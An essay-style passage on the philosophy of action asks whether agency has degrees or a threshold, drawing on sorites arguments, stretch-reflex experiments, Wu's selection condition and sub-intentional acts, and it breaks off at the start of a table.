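# Whether agency comes in degrees or has a threshold

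## What it means for agency to come in degrees or to have a threshold

Agency is the capacity to act. A woman who shuts a window exercises this capacity, but the gust that blew it open does not, even though it also moved the window. Philosophers use the word to separate things that do something from things that only undergo events or pass them on. Short definitions don't explain much more than this. Defining agency as the power to make things happen is too broad because, as Ferrero points out in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), the sun would then exercise agency in causing sunburn, and vinegar in curdling milk.

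Philosophers disagree about whether being an agent is all-or-nothing. On a threshold view, something must meet a definite condition to be an agent at all. On a gradualist view, things have agency to different degrees, much as they have weight or warmth. Most of the older literature concerns people and other animals, but the dispute now extends to computing, where engineers often call their programs "agents". In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, Facal (2026) describes the resulting confusion. AI researchers often use the word without implying an inner life or moral responsibility, philosophers typically mean a member of a moral community, and people switch between the two senses in public debate.

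### From reflexes to deliberation

An action is an exercise of agency, something a system does (such as putting the kettle on) rather than something that happens in it (such as a nosebleed). A reflex is a largely fixed response to a stimulus, like a blink when a fly heads for the eye. A sub-intentional act seems to be the person's own doing although no intention lies behind it, as when a woman absorbed in a newspaper runs her tongue along her teeth. An intentional action is something a person does with an intention and, on most accounts, for a reason, such as turning on a lamp because the room has grown dark. Deliberation is weighing considerations for and against options before choosing one, as when someone spends a week deciding whether to take a job in another city.

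The blink, the tongue, the lamp and the job, in that order, look like a progression. The fly almost entirely determines the blink. The decision about the job depends on what the woman wants, what she believes and what she thinks worth having, and new information could change it at any point. Gradualists place animal behaviour, such as a dog chasing a ball, in between, and see no gap between neighbouring cases. Ferrero suggests that people find sneezing, children laughing at a clown and compulsive behaviour hard to classify because these cases share some features of clear doings and lack others.

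A movement can rank high in agency by one measure and low by another. A goalkeeper's dive is intentional, but the flight of the ball determines almost everything about it within a fraction of a second. An idle movement of the tongue has less purpose than the dive but is freer from outside control, since it depends on hardly any stimulus. Anyone who proposes a single continuum of agency therefore has to explain what it measures.

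### Five claims

Someone who holds that agency "is a matter of degree", or that it "has a threshold", may mean any of five things.

1. Agency has a sharp threshold. Some condition settles every possible case, and no agent is more of an agent than another.
2. Agency has a threshold with a vague boundary. Being an agent is still all-or-nothing, but there are borderline cases, in which it is unclear whether the word applies even to a person who knows all the relevant facts.
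3. Agency has a minimum and varies in degree above it. Below the minimum there is none. This is the mixed view.
4. Agency comes in degrees all the way down. The scale has no point at which agency begins, and to call something "an agent" is to compare it with other things.
5. Agency has several dimensions and no single scale. A system can be high in one respect and low in another, and then the question which of two systems is more of an agent may have no answer.

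Let a(x) be the amount of agency that x has. On the mixed view, x is an agent when a(x) exceeds a fixed minimum, and a(x) can keep rising above that minimum. If degrees go all the way down, there is no fixed minimum, and x counts as an agent when a(x) exceeds a standard that varies with what the speaker is comparing x to. If agency has several dimensions, a(x) is a list of scores instead of a single number, and x ranks at least as high as y only if it scores at least as high on every dimension. If x plans further ahead but y needs less supervision, neither ranks above the other until someone decides how to weigh planning against independence, which the scores alone don't determine.

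Some of these claims can be held together. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) treats agency as having many dimensions but also holds that some things have no agency at all. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to anchor on a reef has a modest claim to be an agent, while a grain of sand in the same current has none, even if it traces the same path.

Agency can also be divided into levels. At the symposium that Facal reports, the philosopher Jeff Sebo described minimal agency as goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the capacity to revise those beliefs and desires in light of reasons. Each level has its own threshold. Whether a higher level also means more agency depends on how the levels relate, a question that Ferrero raises. If each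 level adds capacities and leaves the simpler ones unchanged, a creature at a higher level plausibly has more agency. But if reason transforms the capacities it joins, human and animal agency are two species of one genus. In that case a person does not rank above a dog on a common scale, just as a square is not more of a shape than a triangle. Matthew Boyle argues for this second view, according to the reading list in Ferrero's *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022).

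### Words with degrees and words without

If agency has a sharp threshold, "agent" is a word like "prime". Every whole number above 1 is either prime or not, 7 is no more prime than 5, and enough arithmetic can settle any case.

Adjectives like "tall" work differently, because they assign each thing a degree on a scale, such as height for "tall" and cost for "expensive", according to the linguists Kennedy and McNally in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005). To call something expensive is to say that its cost is above a standard, which comes from a comparison class. In their example, the Mars Pathfinder mission was inexpensive for a space mission but very expensive among things named "Pathfinder", a class that includes compasses and mountain bikes.

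Other words have degrees and a built-in minimum. One towel can be wetter than another, but a dry towel is not wet at all. Kennedy and McNally's examples include "awake", "open" and "bent". A baby can be more awake now than a few minutes ago, but any degree of wakefulness above zero is enough for it to be awake. They support the distinction by testing which words sound right after "fully" or "completely". English speakers accept "fully straight" but find "fully bent" odd, which makes sense if the scale of bending has a lowest point, perfect straightness, and no highest one. "Completely" sounds wrong with both "tall" and "short".

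Something can have some height without being tall, so "tall" differs from "wet" even if height also has a zero. That is enough for the question of agency, though Kennedy and McNally rely on the test to answer the objection that age and cost have zeros too. If "agent" resembles "wet", whether a bacterium is an agent has the same answer whoever asks, but if it resembles "tall", a bacterium could be an agent compared with chemicals and not compared with mammals, and neither judgment need be mistaken.

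Ordinary usage will not show which of these models is correct, because people use minimum words loosely. For example, people say "I'm not awake yet" at breakfast. Kennedy and McNally suggest that such remarks may be strictly false but close enough to the truth to be useful. Similarly, someone who denies that a motion-sensitive light switch is an agent may mean that it has no agency, or only that it has too little to be worth mentioning. Chai and Railton grant the switch the most basic form of agency and add that people do not credit it with much.

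A similar question arises about consciousness. In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz examine whether "more conscious than" makes sense, and conclude that it does. On their account, a gradable adjective must accept expressions such as "slightly" and "more than", and must also go with a property that has degrees. According to *Degrees of Consciousness*, whether consciousness really has degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Whether agency has degrees probably depends on the correct theory of agency in the same way. If an agent is whatever can form intentions, agency has degrees only if that ability does, whereas the case for degrees is much easier to make if agency consists in control over outcomes.

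### Borderline cases and degrees

Finding a borderline case does not show that a property has degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* opens with the riddle of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. No further fact about the man's neck would settle the question, because speakers never needed a rule for two-headed men. Yet one victim is not more decapitated than another. Similarly, if a philosopher cannot tell whether a sneeze is an action, the sneeze is at most a borderline case, which a threshold with a vague boundary explains as well as a scale would.

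Agency could have a threshold even if its ingredients come in degrees. Age increases continuously, but in many countries people legally become adults on their eighteenth birthday, and a sixty-year-old is no more an adult in law than a thirty-year-old. Memory, foresight and the ability to learn all vary from one creature to the next, but a creature might need a certain amount of them to be an agent at all. According to Facal's summary, Clémence Bergerot, a researcher who spoke at the symposium, suggested that artificial systems show varying degrees of "agency-like capacities". A threshold theorist could accept this and still hold that none of these systems is an agent.

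A property can come in degrees and also have a threshold, as wetness does. The threshold can even be at the top of the scale. One glass may be fuller than another, but strictly speaking only a glass filled to the brim is full. Someone could therefore accept that some animals come closer to agency than others and still reserve the word for adult humans.

Vagueness and degrees are independent of each other. "Prime" is neither vague nor a matter of degree, while "tall" is both. "Decapitated" is vague but has no degrees. "Bent", as a geometer might use it, has degrees but also a sharp minimum, since any departure from a straight line counts.

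### The argument by small steps

People may conclude that agency has no threshold because they see no obvious gap between reflexes and deliberate choices. This reasoning has the form of the sorites, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), an argument of this type needs a series of cases ordered along whatever dimension decides whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must clearly apply at one end and clearly not apply at the other.

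Imagine, then, a series of a thousand movements. Number 1 is the blink. Number 1,000 is the woman's signature on the contract for the new job, after her week of deliberation. Each movement depends slightly less on a stimulus than the one before it, or slightly more on what the person wants and thinks. The argument goes:

1. Movement 1 is not an action.
2. For every n, if movement n is not an action, then movement n + 1 is not an action, because so small a difference cannot turn a happening into a doing.
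3. Therefore movement 1,000 is not an action.

But signing a contract is plainly an action. The argument also works equally well in reverse. If we start from the signature and take a little away at each step, we conclude that the blink is an action too. A gradualist who uses small steps to extend agency to reflexes therefore has no better case than a sceptic who uses the same steps to deny agency to people.

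The argument does prove that its step premise and the two verdicts at the ends cannot all be true. Almost everyone will keep the verdicts, and so must reject the step premise. In classical logic, rejecting it has the uncomfortable consequence that there is a sharp threshold, which the argument seemed to rule out. There must be some n such that movement n is not an action and movement n + 1 is.

Philosophers of vagueness have responded to this problem in several ways. Epistemicists accept the sharp boundary and hold that nobody can discover where it lies. Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making the word precise. Each way puts a cut-off somewhere in the series, so it is true that there is a cut-off. But different ways put it in different places, so it is not true of any particular movement that the cut-off falls there. Others allow the sentence "movement 500 is an action"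 to be partly true. This grades the truth of the sentence rather than the amount of agency in the movement, so it is not gradualism about agency. If an executioner cut off one head of a two-headed man, one could similarly call it half true that he decapitated the man. Adding a middle zone of unclear cases does not remove the difficulty, because the edges of that zone are also unclear, just as nobody can tell exactly when twilight begins.

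None of these responses requires agency to have degrees. The argument also does not make the difference between the blink and the signature any smaller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to childhood, one day at a time, from a newborn to a person 36,500 days old. Readers do not conclude that centenarians are children, or that children and adults hardly differ. A gradualist who wants to infer degrees of agency from a smooth series needs the further premise that agency consists in the features that increase along the series, so that having more of them means having more agency.

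A threshold theorist can also question whether the series is smooth. If action requires an intention, and an intention is either present or absent, then two neighbouring movements among the thousand differ a great deal, even if an onlooker would see almost no difference. In *Degrees of Intention*, McGinn is drawn to the idea that intentions are all or nothing. He finds it hard to know what a lukewarm intention would be, or what it would mean to decide only weakly to go swimming. But he is torn, and whether the series is smooth still has to be established case by case.

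### Agents, acts and responsibility

One woman could make all thousand movements, and she would be an agent throughout, whether she was blinking or signing. Ferrero distinguishes two uses of the word "agent". A man whose arm jerks in a spasm is not the agent of that movement, but he is still an agent in the sense of a being with the capacity to act, and he remains one even while unconscious. How we classify a single movement therefore doesn't settle whether the creature making it is an agent. Since a series from reflex to deliberation ranks acts, ranking agents would require a different series, perhaps from bacteria to people or from newborns to adults.

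McGinn holds that reasons have degrees, since people believe and desire things more or less strongly, but that actions do not, since a person either does something or doesn't. If he is right, gradualism about acts is false, but gradualism about agents could still be true, because a capacity may have degrees even if its exercises do not. For example, a swimmer either completes a length of the pool or doesn't, but some swimmers can complete far more lengths than others.

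Control, skill and responsibility also come in degrees, and it is easy to mistake these for degrees of agency. A concert pianist plays a sonata with more skill than her pupil, but both are playing it. A driver with numb fingers has less control of the wheel than usual but is still driving. A creature can also act without being responsible at all. A dog that chases a stranger is doing something, and Ferrero allows that it may have reasons, but nobody can ask the dog to justify itself or hold it to account. Evidence that one creature has more control than another bears on degrees of agency only if agency consists at least partly in control, which some threshold theorists will deny.

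### Who holds which view

The most familiar threshold view derives from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who tied action to intention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) takes the essential property to be an ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. Longin defends a gradual concept of agency. Chai and Railton give each system a profile across several dimensions, as does Dung (2025) in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Sebo's scheme comes closest to the mixed view, with minimal agency at the bottom and richer forms above it. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, also looks for the minimal conditions that simple behaviour must meet to count as agency.

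## Whether the stretch reflex ends where voluntary movement begins

A sudden stretch makes a muscle contract. Doctors test this stretch reflex by tapping the tendon below the kneecap. In the arm, the contraction comes in stages a few hundredths of a second apart, and the later stages depend on what the person is trying to do. Gradualists can therefore cite the stretch reflex as a case where reflex seems to turn gradually into action.

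### What happens when a motor jerks a held arm

Suppose a man is holding a handle still when a motor jerks it and bends his elbow, stretching the triceps at the back of his arm. Electrodes on his skin pick up three periods of activity in the muscle. The short-latency response begins about 20 milliseconds after the stretch, and the long-latency response begins after 50 to 60 milliseconds. The fastest voluntary responses begin after 90 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions*. The long-latency response has puzzled researchers for more than 60 years, as Pruszynski, Kurtzer and Scott (2011) note in *The long-latency reflex is composed of at least two functionally independent processes*.

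The short-latency response comes so early that the signal has time only to reach the spinal cord and return. The long-latency response comes late enough for the signal to pass through the brain. In *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations*, Pruszynski (2014) reviews the evidence that part of this later response passes through the primary motor cortex, a region that sends commands to the muscles. Some of this evidence comes from people with Klippel-Feil syndrome whose nerve pathways from this region branch to both sides of the body, so that moving one hand also moves the other. When experimenters jerk a finger on one hand, the short-latency response occurs only in that hand, but the long-latency response occurs in both. The signal must therefore have reached the motor cortex, or gone beyond it, before the outgoing command branched to both hands.

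### Resisting and letting go

In 1956 the physiologist P. H. Hammond reported that a prior instruction could change an "apparently involuntary" response of this kind. In the standard version of the experiment, a participant holds the elbow at a set angle against a steady force, and a motor adds brief extra pushes. The experimenter tells the participant beforehand either to resist the pushes or to let go. The instruction has a large effect on the long-latency response and usually little or none on the short-latency one.

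Calancie and Bawa (1985) found the same pattern in single motor units, each of which consists of one nerve cell and the muscle fibres it drives. They stretched a wrist muscle after giving one of three instructions. The instruction did not change how likely a unit was to fire in the short-latency period, but it clearly affected firing in the long-latency period.

In 2008 Pruszynski and colleagues replaced the spoken instructions with visual targets, which let them check that people were doing the task. The same push could drive the hand into one target or out of another. The target did not affect muscle activity between 20 and 45 milliseconds after the push, but it did affect activity between 45 and 105 milliseconds, in much the same way as it affected voluntary activity between 120 and 180 milliseconds. When the experimenters set out five targets in a line, this long-latency response increased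 steadily with the distance to the target. When they arranged targets around the hand, the response varied smoothly with the target's direction.

The instruction changes the long-latency response too early for voluntary activity to explain it. Forgaard, Franks and colleagues (2015) tested this by varying the precision and complexity of the required movement, which delays the voluntary response. The instruction still made a difference from about 50 milliseconds. But the two responses are still linked. In a later experiment, Forgaard and colleagues (2019) asked people only to imagine resisting, or to respond with the other hand. On about 40% of the imagery trials and half of the other-hand trials, the stretched wrist muscles responded anyway during the voluntary period. The long-latency response increased only on those trials, so imagining resistance was not enough by itself to increase it.

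The short-latency response is less rigid than the classic experiments suggest. In *Stretch-evoked motor responses in the brainstem are modulated by task instructions*, as in those experiments, the ten participants had larger long-latency responses when they resisted than when they yielded, with no significant difference in the short-latency ones. But in *Assistive Loading Promotes Goal-Directed Tuning of Stretch Reflex Gains*, participants saw which target they would have to reach for, and a robot then moved the hand 3.5 centimetres before they could start. The short-latency response was weaker when the coming reach would lengthen the muscle, especially if the muscle had carried no load beforehand. A weaker reflex makes such a reach easier. Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou (2025) suggest in *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses* that this tuning extends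 to the stretch sensors inside the muscles, provided that people have more than 250 milliseconds to prepare. So a person's goals can affect even the fastest response, but only through preparation before the push.

### A frog that wipes without its brain

Flexible, well-aimed movement does not need a brain. If an experimenter irritates the skin on the forelimb of a spinal frog, whose spinal cord is no longer connected to its brain, the frog brings up a hind leg and wipes the spot. This does not settle whether agency begins where the brain gets involved.

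Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980) triggered this wipe with electrical or chemical stimulation and found that it has two stages. The frog first brings its hind leg to an intermediate posture, which is the same wherever the forelimb is, and then makes a movement that depends on the forelimb's position. At the end of the wipe, every joint of the hind leg except the hip is fully extended, and the angle of the hip varies with the position of the forelimb. The spinal cord must combine information about which patch of skin is irritated with information about how the body is arranged, because a single fixed movement for each patch would miss whenever the forelimb had moved.

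Movements like these led the physiologist Eduard Pflüger to credit the spinal cord with perception, logic and even consciousness, as Prochazka, Clarac, Loeb and colleagues (2000) recount in *What do reflex and voluntary mean?* Few people would now go that far. Animals in this condition rarely move unless something stimulates them, and a frog could aim accurately at an itch without wanting or deciding anything. But if agency consists in adjusting a movement so that it reaches its target, the spinal frog has some. Anyone who denies that the frog has any agency therefore has to say what else agency requires.

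### Two kinds of movement or one continuum

Prochazka and four other researchers who study the control of movement wrote their article after a 1998 workshop where they had hoped to agree on what "reflex" and "voluntary" mean, but couldn't. They think the view closest to what most brain scientists believe comes from the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, who in 1884 placed all movements on a continuum from the most to the least automatic.

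Wolpaw defends a continuum of this kind. He holds that all behaviour is a response to stimuli, and that behaviours differ in how recent those stimuli are. A tap on the tendon predicts the jerk of the leg a moment later. The sudden appearance of an old acquaintance does not predict whether or how a man will say hello, because that depends on their past dealings, his mood and much else in his history. The long-latency response is midway between these cases, since it depends on both the push and an instruction given a little earlier. Training can make even the tendon jerk stronger or weaker, and to that extent Wolpaw counts it as voluntary, so it is not at the very end of the scale.

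Loeb instead separates behaviour into distinct categories. He defines a reflex as a triggered response that a person cannot voluntarily modify once it has started, even if she influenced its strength beforehand. By this definition, the long-latency response is a reflex, however much it depends on the instruction. Walking belongs to a middle category of "preprogrammed" behaviour, which runs by itself but slowly enough for the person to correct it. Loeb reserves "voluntary" for behaviour that continues only under conscious control.

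Rothwell calls a movement voluntary if the person can interrupt it, whether or not they are conscious of making it. He notes that this ability comes in degrees. Someone with Tourette's syndrome can hold back a tic for a while before the urge becomes too strong. In alien limb syndrome, a rare result of a stroke, a patient's arm may reach out and grasp things against her will, and she may have to sit on the hand to stop it. She is fully aware of the movement, which looks purposeful, but she does not control it.

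Clarac would confine the word "reflex" to the simplest nerve connections and to responses that experimenters provoke in a subject at rest. One of his reasons is that the same stimulus can have opposite effects. If someone moves the leg of an inactive stick insect, its leg muscles resist, but when the insect is active, the same pathway assists the movement.

Prochazka proposed scoring each movement by adding up weighted attributes, such as whether the person can suppress it, whether she is conscious of it, and whether it is learnt or innate. One colleague called this "a classic example of bad pseudo-science". In the scoring, blinks and tendon jerks always earned some points for being voluntary, and deliberate hand movements earned some for being reflexes, because people often make them without attention. A patient's alien arm would score high on complexity and awareness but low on control,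 so its total would depend on how these attributes were weighted.

### From continuous physiology to degrees of agency

Even if Wolpaw is right that every movement falls somewhere between purely reflex and purely voluntary, his scale does not seem to measure agency. A dog that has often heard a bell before meals salivates when it hears the bell again. Its salivation counts as partly voluntary by Wolpaw's definition because it depends on remote stimuli as well as recent ones, but salivating is something that happens to the dog. Wolpaw also expects the class of reflexes to grow as neuroscientists trace more of the connections between stimulus and response. But tracing the nerve pathways behind a man's greeting to his friend would not make the greeting any less his own doing.

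Speed is also a poor measure of agency. The arm's three responses occur in sequence, but a later response does not necessarily involve more agency. Blushing, for example, takes far longer than any of them and is not an action.

The long-latency response may also be less of an intermediate case than it looks. Pruszynski and colleagues found in 2011 that it is the sum of at least two processes that overlap in time, one that adjusts automatically to the load on the muscle, as the short-latency response does, and one that depends on the position of the target, as voluntary movement does. A mixture of two distinct processes could look like a halfway stage between them. This doesn't prove that there are two kinds of process, since the one that depends on the target may itself have degrees. But the intermediate appearance of the whole response is only weak evidence for a continuum between reflex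 and voluntary movement.

A threshold theorist can add that these experiments involve an action from the start. The man has agreed to keep his hand on the target and is already doing so when the motor moves. His long-latency response helps carry out that intention, much as separate finger movements help carry out the intention to type a word. On this account, the response is part of an action and does not have to be half an action itself. The findings of Forgaard and colleagues fit this well, because the response increased only when people actually went on to resist. Parts of an action can also be unlike the whole. When a woman raises her arm, muscles in her back tighten to keep her balanced. She does not notice this, and Prochazka points out that she cannot prevent it without also stopping the arm.

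The gradualist's best answer is to define the scale of agency, perhaps as the extent to which a movement depends on the agent's own aims. Experimenters can measure this by changing the aim, keeping the push the same and recording how much the muscle's response changes. By this measure, the long-latency response ranks above the short-latency one, and the voluntary response probably ranks above both. But a threshold theorist can accept all these measurements and say they show how thoroughly an intention controls the body once the person has one.

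Someone could also take the continuum to show that voluntary movements are reflexes. In 1863 the physiologist Ivan Sechenov argued that all human movements are chains of reflexes and that their spontaneity is an illusion. The philosopher Galen Strawson makes a similar claim about decisions in a passage that Wu quotes in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*. He says that what people experience as the act of choosing is "really just reflex", though a rational one. Sechenov and the gradualist can agree about all of the physiology, so their disagreement seems to be about what an action is.

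### Wu's selection condition

The philosopher Wayne Wu has proposed a condition for agency that reflexes fail to meet. A woman at breakfast sees a cup and a newspaper, and she could pick up either or push either away. She can't carry out all four pairings of target and response at once, so one has to be selected if she is to do anything. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, and in *The Structure of Agency* he argues that having to solve such problems is necessary for agency. He holds that attention solves them by selecting the target that guides the response.

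His argument, which he defends in *Action always involves attention* (2019), begins with the pure reflex, in which one stimulus leads to one response and no alternative is open. Giving a creature more pure reflexes would not make it an agent, because each stimulus would still determine the response. With two stimuli and two responses, such a creature has only two links, one for each stimulus, whereas the woman at breakfast has all four possible links. According to Wu, action requires such alternatives, and something must then select one of the links.

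This gives a plausible result for the spinal frog, which has many possible stimuli and many possible wipes. If the site of the itch and the position of the limbs together determine the wipe, the frog has many reflexes but nothing to select. Fukson and colleagues found that the hip angle varied when the frog wiped repeatedly, but variation alone is not selection, since a stiff lock may also turn a different distance each time without selecting how far.

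The held arm is harder to classify. A push to the left or right, combined with a decision to resist or yield, gives the four links that Wu requires. But the man has chosen between resisting and yielding before the motor starts, and only one response is ready when the push comes. Defenders of Wu's condition can say that the man made the selection when he adopted the instruction, and that the long-latency response carries it out. The response alone would then be a reflex within a larger action.

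Whether the condition is sharp depends on how we count options. The difference between one option and two is definite, but in the experiment with five targets, the muscle responded more strongly the further away the target was. We could describe this as five responses or as one response at five strengths, and the recordings fit both descriptions equally well. It is also unclear when an alternative counts as open. Weeks of training can change a tendon jerk, and a few hundred milliseconds of preparation can change the short-latency response, but nothing changes either once the stimulus has arrived. The same reflex therefore has alternatives over a month but none over a hundredth of a second. Prochazka concludes that few movements, if any, are purely reflexive. If so, Wu is contrasting action with something that may never occur in a living body. These difficulties would make the threshold vague,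 but they would not make agency a matter of degree, since a woman who chooses among twenty cups need not be more of an agent than a woman who chooses between two.

Other critics object to the condition itself. *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) reads Wu as requiring a choice among several causally possible alternatives, and objects that some intentional actions are causally inevitable. A mother who sees her child fall into a pond may be unable to do anything but jump in, but jumping in is clearly something she does. Wu might answer that she has the general ability to do other things, even if she could not have exercised it just then. He also offers a weaker claim, that most actions of interest to philosophers solve selection problems. This claim is easier to accept, but it cannot serve as a threshold because it allows for actions that involve no selection.

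In *Attention as Selection for Action*, Henry asks whether the selecting is itself an action or a reflex. If it is an action, it poses its own selection problem, which would take a further act of attention to solve, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the agent seems to contribute nothing. Henry believes that Wu's account can be developed to avoid this dilemma. The same question arises for the stick insect. Ulrich Bässler, one of the biologists who studied its reflexes, compared its sensory pathways to a parliament whose members vote for different responses, with a weighted sum deciding the result. If settling which response occurs in this way is enough for selection, a stick insect can meet Wu's threshold. If it isn't, Wu's condition needs to specify what makes a selection the creature's own.

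## Whether idle tongue movements and absent-minded acts need an intention

On the best-known account, intention is what makes a movement someone's own doing. A woman who turns on a lamp means to do something, unlike a man whose knee jerks when a doctor taps it. Idle and absent-minded movements are hard for this account to explain because people seem to make them without meaning to do anything.

### Davidson's spilled coffee

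Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, begins an essay that first appeared in 1971 with an ordinary morning. He wakes to the sound of someone practising the violin, dozes, gets up, shaves, stumbles on the edge of a rug and spills his coffee. Getting up and shaving are things he does. Waking and stumbling happen to him, and he suggests that dozing is a borderline case. Whether spilling the coffee is an action depends on how it came about:

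- He tips out the coffee on purpose.
- He tips out the contents of the cup on purpose, but thinks they are tea.
- Someone jogs his hand.

He spilled his coffee in all three cases, but only the first two are actions. When he thought the cup held tea, he did not spill the coffee intentionally, but he did intentionally empty the cup, which was the same event. When someone jogged his hand, he intended nothing about the event, however we describe it.

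Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if he did it intentionally under at least one description. Further such descriptions do not make the event any more of an action. As the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby summarises the view, a person shows agency only if she has done something intentionally.

This condition allows for mistakes, which nobody can make intentionally. A man who misreads a sign is still reading it, and an officer who torpedoes the Bismarck, thinking it is the Tirpitz, has still sunk a ship. The condition also requires some self-knowledge, since Davidson thinks a person must know what he is doing under some description, though that description can be trivial. Most people couldn't say how their fingers move when they tie their shoelaces, but they know they are moving them in whatever way ties the laces.

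Davidson's condition is a threshold, but he does not present it as perfectly sharp. He looks for a "fairly definite" class of events and expects to oversimplify and set some exceptions aside.

### Anscombe's question

Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), uses the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason, to identify intentional actions. *Anscombe's Account of Voluntary Action in Intention* (Narboux 2020) goes through an example in which a man is moving his arm up and down. The answer to "Why?" is that he is pumping. He is pumping to refill a house's water supply, and he is refilling it to poison the people who live there. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, the question does not apply if the person is unaware of doing the thing.

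A person asked why they are doing something can answer "for no particular reason" and still be acting intentionally, as people often are when they doodle. But Anscombe holds that if everyone always gave this answer, there would be no such question as "why?" and no intentional action.

A woman runs her tongue along her teeth while she reads the newspaper. If her husband asks why she is doing that, she may reply "Was I?", in which case his question did not apply. But if she notices the movement and carries on for no reason, the question does apply, and she is now moving her tongue intentionally. The movement may be the same before and after she notices it.

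On Anscombe's view, this need not mean that the woman starts to act only when she notices. Narboux points out that *Intention* has a category of movements that are voluntary but not intentional, and that Anscombe later equated human action with voluntary action. Philosophers often cite Anscombe and Davidson together for the view that action requires intention, but of the two, only Davidson is committed to it.

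### Acting without any intention

The idle movement of the tongue is Brian O'Shaughnessy's example. O'Shaughnessy (2008), in *The Will*, a book that first appeared in 1980, devotes a chapter to acts of this kind, which he calls sub-intentional. In a version from 1973, a reader moves his toes. As an objection to Davidson, the example works like this:

1. The woman is moving her tongue. It is not just that her tongue is moving.
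2. There is no description under which she is moving it intentionally.
3. Therefore some actions are not intentional under any description.

The case for the first premise is that when the woman notices the movement, she finds that she has been doing it and can stop at once, unlike someone who notices that he has hiccups. The case for the second is that she was not even aware of her tongue, and was not moving it to clean her teeth, pass the time or annoy her husband. In *Agents and Their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) also defend the conclusion that some human actions are not intentional under any description.

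Helen Steward argues more generally in *Sub-Intentional Actions and the Over-Mentalization of Agency* (2009) that the standard view reads too many mental states into action. Its defenders must find an intention, or a suitable belief and desire, behind every scratch of the chin or shift in a chair, and they risk attributing these states to people only because the theory requires them.

Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, similarly complains that philosophers, by concentrating on intentional actions, overlook habitual, skilled and very fast actions, as well as those that emotions cause directly. He thinks this is partly because people so readily explain such actions, even their own, by beliefs and desires. But many habitual and skilled actions easily pass Davidson's test. A driver who changes gear without thinking is intentionally driving home, and changing gear is part of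 how she does it. The idle tongue movement is a harder case because the woman is not doing anything else by moving her tongue.

If these critics are right, intention is the wrong threshold for action, but there could still be another. O'Shaughnessy himself argues that every physical action involves trying, which he distinguishes from intending. The tongue movement can meet this condition, but he also holds that people are immediately aware of trying whenever they act. It is hard to see how a woman who has not noticed her tongue could be aware of trying to move it, unless a person can be aware of something without attending to it.

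According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers trace agency to a power to start actions, which people can use for no reason and without a prior intention. Steward bases agency on a creature's power to settle what its body does, and she applies this account to other species in *Animal Agency*. A creature might simply have or lack such a power.

John Hyman's theory leaves more room for degrees. As Bianchi explains in *On Action and Integration*, Hyman holds that a human action results from the integrated working of a person's cognitive and motor systems. His theory does not mention intention or the will. Systems can be more or less integrated, so a gradualist could try to build on this idea. But Bianchi criticises the theory as an account of what makes an action human. It also does not clearly settle the tongue case, since we would first need to know how far the woman's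 cognitive systems are involved.

### Whether the threshold can survive the tongue

Defenders of the intention threshold can deny that the woman is doing anything with her tongue. They might also distinguish idle movements by their cause. Some come from restlessness or mild discomfort, and a person who shifts her foot because it aches may intend to ease the ache, even if she hardly notices. Others may come from stray activity in the nervous system, and these would be no more her doing than a twitch of the eyelid.

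This is plausible for some fidgeting, but it doesn't fit the tongue very well. Unlike an eyelid's twitching, the tongue's movement is coordinated, follows the line of the teeth, and stops when the woman wants it to. Her ability to stop it is evidence that the movement is her action, but not proof. People can hold their breath for a minute, but few would call every breath they take in their sleep an action.

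A second defence is that the movement does involve an intention, but one too slight to notice. People can clearly have intentions they don't attend to. In an example from McDowell (2011), a person crossing a street does not form a separate intention for each step. The person has one lasting intention to cross, which changes form as they move forward. Davidson could treat tying shoelaces the same way, since the intention to tie them covers every finger movement.

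The woman has no such larger intention that includes moving her tongue. She is reading the newspaper, and moving her tongue is not part of reading it. If she intends anything by the movement, she must intend just to move her tongue in that way. But an intention sets a standard that a person can fail to meet. Someone who intends to cross the street and ends up back on the same pavement has failed. If the woman's tongue stopped halfway along her teeth, or went left instead of right, she would not have failed at anything.

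Counting the brain signal that makes the tongue move as an intention would defeat the purpose of the intention threshold, which was to exclude movements like tics. The brain also sends signals to the muscles during a tic, so the tongue movement would meet the threshold only because almost every movement would.

The third defence is that the movement is an action only in a derivative sense, which the standard view already allows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person turns on a light and so alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. Alerting the burglar counts as her action only because she turned on the light intentionally. The tongue movement does not derive from an intentional action in this way, because the woman does not move her tongue by reading.

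But she can also move her tongue on purpose, and perhaps the idle movement uses the same ability to act intentionally, even though she doesn't intend it. O'Shaughnessy conceded something similar in 1973, when he wrote that senseless movements could not be the only actions in the universe. If so, an agent must be able to act intentionally, but not all of its actions have to be intentional.

I think this is the best of the three defences, though it gives up Davidson's condition for acts and keeps only a condition for agents. It also needs another way to distinguish idle tongue movements from an eyelid twitch, since the woman can move her eyelid on purpose too. The obvious candidate is control, which comes in degrees. Pacherie sees a wider problem with this approach, which is that philosophers who begin with intentional agency find it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler.

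### Rigato's spectrum and its dividing line

In *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, Rigato (2019) sorts human behaviour into seven kinds and orders them by how much the person is involved. She relies mainly on people's reports of how it feels to move in each way.

| Kind | Examples | What produces it | Can the person stop it? |
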